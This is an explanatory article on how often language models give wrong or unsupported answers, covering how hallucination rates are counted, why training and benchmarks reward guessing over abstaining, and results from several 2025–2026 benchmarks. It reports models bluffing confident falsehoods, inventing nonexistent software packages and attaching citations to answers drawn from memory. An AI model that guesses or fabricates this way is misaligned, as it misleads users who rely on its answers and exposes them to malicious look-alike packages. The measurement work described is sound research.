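# How reliable language models are on everyday tasks: error rates by task difficulty and model tier

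## What counts as an error, and how a hallucination rate is calculated

Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Given some text, a model calculates which short piece of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is finished. People use these assistants to look up facts, summarise reports, draft email and build spreadsheets. How often the result is wrong depends on the task, the model and, to a surprising degree, the method of counting errors.

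In pretraining, the first stage of training, models learn from a very large body of text. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that text isn't labeled true or false, so a model learns only from examples of fluent language. Large models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows regular patterns. Patterns can't supply a person's birthday, but a model that never learned the date can still give one, correctly formatted and confidently worded. Later training and access to documents or a web search reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

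### False claims, unsupported claims and other failures

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, the chatbots gave three different titles and three different years, all wrong. These are false claims about the world, and a reader can catch them only by checking a source outside the conversation.

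A claim can also be an error because it contradicts a document that the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented news article in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' forecasts. In the model's summary, the revenue is correct but the company beats the forecasts. Summarisation researchers have long used an even stricter standard, which counts a statement missing from the document as an error even if it is true.

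A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Many outputs fail without containing one. A contract summary may leave out the termination clause, a spreadsheet formula may skip a row, or a slide file may not open. The error rate is the share of outputs that fail the task for any reason, including these.

The line between errors and hallucinations is not clear-cut. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 every time. They class this as a hallucination because the answer contradicts the user's prompt, though it could equally be called a miscount. Liu and colleagues classify an output by the picture of the world it implies. In one of their examples, somebody tells an agent (a language model that acts through tools over several steps) to press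 "Submit" on a payment page that has no such button. An agent that claims to be clicking it has hallucinated, while one that describes the page correctly and then presses the wrong button has made a planning mistake. In the sections below, faulty arithmetic counts as an error, not a hallucination, unless the benchmark classifies it differently.

Researchers also disagree about the source of truth. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. Liu and colleagues observe that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. The practical solution is to check answers against the documents in grounded tasks, where the answer must come from documents that the model receives or finds, and against real-world facts in other tasks.

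*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games have taken place, *HalluLens* counts this as a factuality error rather than a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model learned. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a similar distinction. This distinction helps developers because the two problems need different fixes. Fresh information would correct the Tokyo answer, but teaching the model to admit ignorance would not. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who relies on the wrong answer, so the broader definition suits everyday work better.

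A model can also abstain, which means saying that it does not know or cannot answer. An abstention misleads nobody, but it leaves the job undone. Most of the confusion over hallucination rates comes from how people count abstentions.

### The denominator

Tests of short factual questions commonly sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* does. This gives a clear count of wrong answers, but the error rate can depend heavily on what that count is divided by. As a hypothetical example, suppose two models are each asked the same 1,000 questions.

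| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong | 300 | 140 |
| Abstained | 100 | 560 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 14% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 33% | 32% |
| Wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses | 75% | 20% |

B looks almost four times safer than A in the last row, but the two are equal in the row above it. A also answers twice as many questions correctly, which none of the three percentages reflects.

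A manager can use wrong answers as a share of all questions to estimate how many false answers will arrive per thousand requests. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have should use the share of attempted questions, and should therefore trust A and B about equally. The share of non-correct responses measures bluffing, or how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of holding back when it failed to produce the right one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this last denominator and includes partly correct answers in it.

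The bluffing measure can get worse when a model improves. Suppose A learns the answers to 50 of the questions on which it used to abstain. It now has 650 right, 300 wrong and 50 abstentions. It makes no new mistakes and is clearly more useful, yet its bluffing rate rises from 75% to 86% because it has fewer non-correct responses in total. The other two measures can improve without the model becoming more useful, since it can answer only the easy questions. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have a perfect score on the share of all questions answered wrongly.

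Whether A or B is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. One way to score them is to give one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and a penalty for a wrong answer. A then scores higher if the penalty is below about 1.9 points, as it would be for a pub quiz, and B scores higher if the penalty is above that, as it would be for a drug dose.

Real models differ in the same way. In September 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small reasoning models. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. A ranking by accuracy would therefore put o4-mini first. Calculated from OpenAI's figures, wrong answers made up 54% of attempted questions for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% for o4-mini, and 33% and 99% of non-correct responses. The newer model has the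 lower error rate whether the denominator is all questions, attempted questions or non-correct responses, but the gap varies from 22 to 66 percentage points.

Bang and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate as the share of attempted questions that a model answers wrongly. They also report how often the model declined a question it should have been able to answer, and how often it was right overall. These two numbers change how models compare. On their short-answer test, GPT-4o answered 53% of all questions correctly, against 32% for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. Yet Llama had the lower hallucination rate, 27% against 45%, because the rate leaves out declined questions, and Llama declined 57% of them while GPT-4o declined 4%.

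Graders split long answers into separate claims and check each one. HalluLens, for instance, splits a single sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan into three claims: that the flag has a chrysanthemum design, that its background is white and that it is square. The rate can then be the share of claims that are wrong, or the share of responses that contain a wrong claim. Liu and colleagues count an entire output as a hallucination if it contains one false claim, so longer answers have more chances to fail. When the rate is counted by claim, a model can keep its error rate low by writing very little, so Bang and colleagues also score how many supported claims a response contains, up to 32.

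OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering the GPT-5 models of August 2025, gives error rates per claim and per response. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For its predecessor, o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The per-response figures count only major errors. A gpt-5-thinking response contained about seven and a half claims on average, and if each had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, nearly three in ten responses would contain some wrong claim. Independence is a crude assumption because mistakes probably cluster, but 4.8% likely still understates the chance that a response contains any false claim. Finished office work can be graded even more strictly, with one missed requirement failing the whole deliverable.

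### Model tier

A model's tier is its place in its maker's range by price and capability, from small and cheap to frontier, the most capable on offer. Tier reflects three separate quantities. Price is what the customer pays, usually per token (a word or piece of a word). Size is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Reasoning effort is how much intermediate text a model may produce before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this text as a long internal chain of thought, in which the model can try different strategies and correct its mistakes.

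Model size, price and effort often rise together, but a maker can raise effort without changing size. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists models from gpt-5-thinking-nano and mini up to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-pro, but the last is gpt-5-thinking run with a setting that uses more computation in parallel. Price per token is also a poor guide to the total cost. Jackson and colleagues gave every model inputs of the same length and found that total token use still varied with reasoning settings and verbosity, so a wordy model with a low price per token can cost more per answer than a concise one with a higher price. Outsiders often don't know a model's size. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares results with parameter counts only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The same page has separate entries for one model at different effort settings, which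 is right because a buyer can choose between them.

None of the three determines how a model behaves when it is unsure, either. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, but in HalluLens the earlier version declined 52% of questions and was wrong on 37% of its attempts, while the later one declined 20% and was wrong on 50% of its attempts. The later version also got more of all the questions right, 40% against 30%. Something in its training had made it more willing to answer.

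The record on reasoning effort is similarly mixed. In OpenAI's early SimpleQA results, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than gpt-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI tentatively suggested that reasoning gave them room to notice when they did not know the answer. In April 2025, however, Techzine reported hallucination rates on an OpenAI evaluation of 16% for o1, 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI explained this partly by saying that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. These models are now old and their scores are of historical interest, but they show that a model that is better overall can still say more false things than another from the same company, and this could happen again.

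### Task difficulty, and why no model has a single rate

Task difficulty means a measured property of a task that makes failure more likely, and the most useful property to measure depends on the kind of work. For facts recalled from memory, it is how rare the fact is. Bang and colleagues, for example, sorted Wikipedia pages into ten bands by a score of each page's importance, which they used to estimate how often its content appears in training data. For grounded tasks, difficulty is measured by the amount of text and the number of files the model must combine. For agents, it is the number of steps, and for office deliverables, it is the number of files and the time a skilled person would need.

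Human time is the most intuitive of these measures, but it doesn't always predict whether a model will get a task right. Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK takes a person about a second, yet DeepSeek-V3 got it wrong in all ten attempts.

The same model can therefore have very different hallucination rates, all of them correctly measured. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares two leaderboards. On the first, models summarise news articles, and the top fifteen have rates between 1.8% and 5.4%. On the second, 26 models answer hard questions from memory, and the rates run from 22% to 94%. Slightly different versions of DeepSeek's V3.2 appear on both, at 5.3% and 82%. The gap is partly due to the task, since a model that is given the article has far less to invent. It is also partly due to the denominator, because the second leaderboard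 divides by non-correct responses. The 82% means that when V3.2 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about four times in five, not that four in five of all its answers were false. Stanford HAI warns that the two scales are not directly comparable.

Smaller choices also change the rate. Jackson and colleagues tell each model beforehand that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, which most people at work never do. Bang and colleagues count an answer that their grader cannot verify as a hallucination, whereas Liu and colleagues would mark such a claim as unknown. The grader is usually another language model, which also makes errors. The one in HalluLens judged correctness accurately about 96% of the time, so a gap of one or two percentage points between models is weak evidence of a real difference. A claim that a model "hallucinates 5% of the time" means very little unless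 the reader knows the task, the benchmark version, the effort setting, whether the model could search, and what the 5% is a share of.

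## Facts recalled from memory: why models guess, and what model size changes

A model without documents or web search has to answer from what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such answers partly to pretraining and partly to how developers grade models afterwards. A bigger model can store more facts like this, but it may still guess at the ones it lacks.

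### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that is easier than writing. They divide all the plausible statements a model might produce into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. In their test, the model must decide whether each statement it is shown is valid. Half of the statements come from the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are drawn at random from E.

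A language model can sit this test without extra training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let it answer "valid" whenever that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and "invalid" otherwise. Write err for the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text, and err_iiv for the share of test questions it gets wrong (iiv is short for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

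err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

If the model accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will produce it at least that often. If it rejects a true statement, it has given that statement too little probability, and since probabilities must add up to one, the missing probability must go to false statements. Both kinds of mistake on the test therefore correspond to errors in the model's writing. The factor of 2 arises because each kind comes from only half of the test.

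The two subtracted terms are usually small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the training data and the share of the model's output made up of statements to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. Pretraining drives this gap towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

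A pretrained model will produce falsehoods wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones. Sometimes the error comes from a limitation of the model. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and Kalai and colleagues point out that models read text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of letter by letter. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and gets the count right. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that never appeared in the training data.

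### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues turn the bound into something that one could estimate from the training data. They call a question a singleton if the data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

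where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them give a date that appears nowhere else. The second term is then about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a calibrated model must make errors at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements the third term grows to about 12 points and the guarantee drops below 8%. That drop comes from the looseness of the proof and doesn't mean that the model has improved.

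Facts that appear only once in the training data, called singletons, help predict a model's mistakes through an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a sample belong to species that turned up only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next bird will belong to a species missing from the sample. Similarly, the share of singletons estimates the share of facts missing from the training data, and users will ask about those facts too. A model is therefore more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears in one obituary than if it appears again and again, as Einstein's does. The bound is also close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that stays calibrated and errs at about the singleton rate.

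The theorem covers pretrained models that are still calibrated, so it doesn't imply that every finished product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a more pessimistic theorem from 2024, that no language model can agree with a computable ground truth on every possible input. The two results seem compatible, because "I don't know" would count as a mismatch under the 2024 theorem but isn't a hallucination in the sense used here.

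*Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treats a statement as true only if it belongs to the distribution of training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by assuming error-free training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher because real data contain mistakes.

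### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train models further to make them useful and truthful, and they judge progress largely by benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model with any chance of being right scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank an honest abstention below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

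Their remedy is to charge a penalty for wrong answers, set by a confidence threshold t. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 (the paper prints 2, which is a slip), and 90% means 9. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where t is 0. The rule also works backwards, so a penalty of k points implies a threshold of k/(k + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which scores products that answer questions from a knowledge base, charges 4 points and so rewards an answer only when the system is at least 80% likely to be right.

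Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, as some human exams do, so that one model could be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the penalty, since another specialised hallucination test would do little while the well-known leaderboards still reward guessing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it measures how often they abstain as shipped. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) is closer to what Kalai and colleagues propose, because it states the penalty in the instructions and changes only that number from run to run.

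Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a confidence p with each answer and averages the reward over a range of thresholds. If all thresholds count equally, the reward is v − (p − v)², where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01. The model gets the highest average reward by answering correctly as often as it can and stating its true chance of being right.

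Training can make a model more or less likely to write "I don't know", which is a string of tokens like any other answer. The two small OpenAI models compared in the previous section both write one token at a time, yet one abstained on about half of its questions and the other hardly ever. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues against the account based on incentives on the grounds that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, so incentives affect the style of its text but can't remove the need to generate some. The paper describes the mechanism correctly, but this weakens the incentives account less than the paper claims.

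The objection does expose the assumption that a model has something like an estimate of its own chance of being right. There is some evidence for this. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. That fits the idea that later training damages an estimate the model already had, although such estimates are much easier to make for multiple-choice questions than for free text.

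Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because they lack a fact and are rewarded for not admitting it, but they do not separate these two causes by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The distinction matters most when comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model should know more of the missing facts but has no obvious reason to guess less often about the rest.

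### AA-Omniscience: hard questions with a penalty for guessing

Jackson and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that follows much of this advice. At its launch in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. An automated agent drafted the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect.

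The questions cover topics that few people ask a chat assistant about, such as coal coke, and only a specialist would know the answers. The error rates below should therefore be well above those for everyday facts.

If c answers are correct, p are partly correct and i are incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

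The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so by the rule above its threshold is 50%. A model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, which would be too lenient a standard for, say, a tax return. Even so, most of the 36 models at launch scored below 0, and a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

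The table gives five results from November 2025. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, released shortly after the launch, come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The figures for the other models come from Jackson and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
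|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 44% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, had one of the lowest hallucination rates of any model and gave the fewest wrong answers of these five. But it did so by seldom answering, and when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer instead of declining on nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right, yet the answers it gave were more likely to be correct than Haiku's.

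The Decoder reports that accuracy rose strongly with size across all the models, but the hallucination rate did not. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better net score than some much larger competitors. Jackson and colleagues also report that the older Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on only 51% of the questions it couldn't get right. This would be expected if size determines how many facts a model holds and later training determines how it responds when it lacks one.

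Scores then rose quickly. Claude 4.1 Opus led at launch with a net score of 4.8, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 within the month. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 26, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. By September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. All these scores are from the original version of the benchmark.

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard that September. Its rate was 1%, far below that of any frontier model. By the formula, it abstained or gave a partly correct answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. The headline results don't list its accuracy, which can't be inferred from the hallucination rate because a model can reach 1% while knowing almost nothing. A model this small has little room for specialist facts, so it probably declined to answer nearly every question.

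In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy to separate good models. Most models' scores fell as a result, so scores from the two versions can't be compared. On the new version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54).

These published figures are enough to work out roughly what each model did:

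- **Claude Fable 5.1** had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. That is a hallucination rate of around 70%.
- **Gemini 4 Carbon** had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its net score implies about 59% right and 5% wrong.
- **Gemini 4 Argon** was outside the top three on net score, so it scored no more than Fable's 46. With a rate of 4%, its accuracy can't have been much above 49%.

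Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also about seventeen more wrong ones. Under the penalty rule, this is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 35%. Fable 5.1 might suit someone collecting leads to check. For anyone who will act on the answers directly, Carbon is the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

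The change of version also altered the incentives. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1 as a set of 3,000 questions. Accuracy on them makes up 10% of the firm's overall index of model intelligence, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The index therefore rewards abstaining in a ranking that developers compete on, much as Kalai and colleagues had asked. The reward is crude, though, because a model that declined every question would earn the full 5%.

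### Recognising a subject and knowing its details

AA-Omniscience shows that larger models recall more facts, but it doesn't show which kind of knowledge improves. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model knows roughly what something is and whether it knows particular facts about it. A program picks a random entry from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million people, places, works and other things. The model must then write an overview of around 200 words that includes three given details. For Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

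An automatic grader first compares the answer with a reference description. If the two are too dissimilar, it concludes that the model doesn't know what the subject is, and the answer counts as an entity-level hallucination. If the answer passes, the grader checks each of the three details. The two rates are

entity-level rate = entity-level hallucinations/(responses − abstentions)

fact-level rate = incorrect details/highest score attainable

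Robertson and colleagues gave 25 models ten rounds of 150 questions. The average entity-level rate fell from 55% for small models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, to 12% for larger proprietary ones. The fact-level rate fell less, from roughly 52% to 27%. Larger models seldom describe the wrong thing altogether, but they still get many details wrong. About 40% of their graded answers contained exactly one wrong detail, which is arguably the hardest kind of error for a reader to spot because everything around it is right.

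Comparing pairs of models from the same maker shows what a customer gets by paying for a higher tier. The fact-level column covers only subjects the model recognised.

| Model | Abstained | Entity-level rate | Fact-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 22% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 11% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 28% |
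| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% |

In the GPT-4.1 and Gemini pairs, where both models almost always answer, the higher-tier model cuts the entity-level error rate by a half or a third, depending on the pair, and reduces errors in the details by less. GPT-5 mini appears to match GPT-5 at recognising subjects, but it declined half of the questions, while GPT-5 declined a tenth.

Even among models that rarely abstain, those of similar size can have very different entity-level hallucination rates. Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 27%, while Qwen2.5 72B had 55%. The rate also depends on how often a model abstains. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognised the same share of subjects, 38.8%, but Gemma produced an entity-level hallucination on 59% of all questions and Llama on 30%, because Llama abstained on nearly a third of them and Gemma on very few.

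The test probably overstates the gap between the two kinds of knowledge. The grader checks details, the harder part, only for subjects a model has recognised, so a small model is tested on the famous subjects it knows, while a large one is also tested on obscure ones. If both had to supply details for the same subjects, small models would likely do worse, and accuracy on details would fall more steeply as models get smaller.

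The fact-level rate also counts omitted details as incorrect, so it isn't purely a hallucination rate. The grader agreed with human judges 79% of the time on subjects and 88% on details, which is good enough for averages over many models but rather weak for comparing two models with similar scores. The proprietary models date from 2025 and have no published sizes, so the averages are stronger evidence of a difference between tiers than of an effect of parameter count.

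### Requests that have no correct answer

Another way to separate difficulty from size is to ask for something that doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible programming requests and 91 similar but reasonable ones, then gave them all to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The right response to an impossible request is to say that it is impossible. If a model instead writes code as though the request could be met, they count this as a hallucination.

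Some of the requests are mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others name a nonexistent package, which would be ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry. When asked to use a made-up JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Of the 17 models, 16 treated the package as real. Mistakes like this are dangerous because an attacker can register a package under the invented name and wait for somebody to install it.

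| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | All plausible but nonexistent items | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The fall from 84% to 32% applies only to theoretical impossibilities. For made-up packages and features, the improvement is much smaller, and Dasu and colleagues found that its correlation with model size was just short of statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, invented code for every nonexistent JavaScript and Rust package.

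This is roughly what the argument about arbitrary facts predicts. Textbooks state the famous impossibility results many times and apply them to many cases, so a larger model has a pattern to learn. But nothing in the spelling of dotenv-vault-lite shows that the package is fictional, and hardly any documents list packages that don't exist. The models did better when the flaw was visible, accepting a misspelled version of a real package's name only 14% of the time, against 94% for a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package.

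Across 1,547 responses to the reasonable requests, the models wrongly refused only once. Reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size and doesn't reason first, did so on 37%. The reasoning model MiniMax-M3 hallucinated least overall, at 23%, and was the only one to improve substantially on plausible fakes. However, it used up its output allowance without giving an answer on 28 of 361 requests, eight of them reasonable.

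The 85% figure is uncertain because it rests on 22 requests and five models, with one response to each request. Dasu and colleagues ran the models up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form and the larger ones at full precision, so some of the apparent benefit of size may come from precision. They consider their cleanest comparison to be the one between the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests overall. The study included no closed frontier models, so its figures can't be applied to the models that most people pay for.

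The requests were also traps, so the rates reflect the traps more than ordinary programming. The same models hallucinated 5% of the time on the reasonable requests. They invented code 64% of the time on requests phrased as a task for internal documentation and 43% of the time on those phrased as a learner's question, although Dasu and colleagues never put the same request in both forms. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%.

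## Answers drawn from documents and web search

When a supplied document contains the answer to a question, a model doesn't have to recall the answer from training, but it can still miss the right passage, report it inaccurately or add information it learned elsewhere.

A search tool may return the wrong page, or the right page may be a PDF that the model can't open. The model may then answer from memory and attach a citation anyway. It is also more likely to miss the relevant passage when it has more files to search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) treats failed retrieval as a separate problem from hallucination. A wrong answer that results from failed retrieval still counts towards the error rate.

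A model can also find the right passage and misstate it. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, gives a passage from a processor manual as an example of difficult text. Five pins set the order in which the processor tries its boot sources, the next three do nothing, and the next two select an Ethernet mode. A summary that said the three unused pins set the boot order would read as smoothly as a correct one.

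The last step, leaving things out, is the least intuitive. In another of Vectara's examples, the author of a news article remembers having a panic attack in a dorm room at 19. A summary that described the author as a student at the time would very likely be correct, but it would fail the strict standard for summaries because that detail isn't in the passage. Fan and colleagues argue that tests of this kind partly measure whether a model follows the instruction to use only the given text, so they aren't a clean measure of its tendency to invent things.

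### Summarising a supplied article

Since 2023, Vectara has tracked how often models add unsupported claims to summaries. SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara* describes the original test, in which each model summarised 1,000 short documents. Over time the best models' scores became similar, and Vectara replaced the documents with 7,731 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. About half are simple and half complex, and Vectara keeps them private.

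Each model receives an article and a prompt to summarise it in under 20% of its original length, using only the information in the article and inferring nothing. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, then compares the summary with the article and scores it from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one serious invention counts the same as a summary with six. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate and reports them separately, and its chart of the top 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

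The test doesn't measure what a summary omits, so a model could get a nearly perfect score by copying only the first sentence of every article.

Vectara launched the new set in November 2025, just after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Google's small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, or about 255 flagged summaries over the full set. Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's best model, had a rate of 13.6%, or about 1,050 flagged summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b were all above 10%.

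Stanford HAI's range of 1.8% to 5.4% for the fifteen best summarisers seems to come from a later snapshot of the same leaderboard. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the launch results and may not follow the same pattern.

Vectara describes all the models with error rates above 10% as thinking models, another name for reasoning models. The results don't quite show that cheap models summarise more faithfully than expensive ones, as people often assume, because Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.2 are both large models and did well. As expected, error rates were consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones, and they generally rose with the length of the article.

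### Why reasoning models had more summaries flagged

One possible explanation is that reasoning models write longer summaries, which are more likely to contain at least one error. If every claim had the same independent chance of being unsupported, whichever model wrote it, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need more than four times as many claims as Flash-Lite's to explain their respective rates of 13.6% and 3.3%. Length probably explains part of the gap, but a difference in length that large seems doubtful when the prompt asks both models to be concise.

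Another possibility is that reasoning models add more inferences, such as the one about the student in the dorm room. The prompt forbids these, so Vectara counts them as errors even when they are true and useful. FaithBench, a collection of summaries annotated by human experts, has labels for "benign" and "questionable" additions as well as the usual ones for supported and unsupported statements. If most of Gemini 3 Pro's flagged summaries contained benign additions, the 13.6% would matter much less to readers. People would have to read a sample of the flagged summaries from both models to find out.

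The classifier may also be wrong. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that an earlier version of the classifier detected hallucinations better than GPT-4 did, but the company was testing its own product, and GPT-4 is now old. FaithBench's designers, some of them at Vectara, chose summaries on which popular automatic detectors disagreed, and the best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 62% on them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported summaries that a detector catches and the share of sound ones that it passes, so random guessing scores 50%. Ordinary summaries should be easier to judge.

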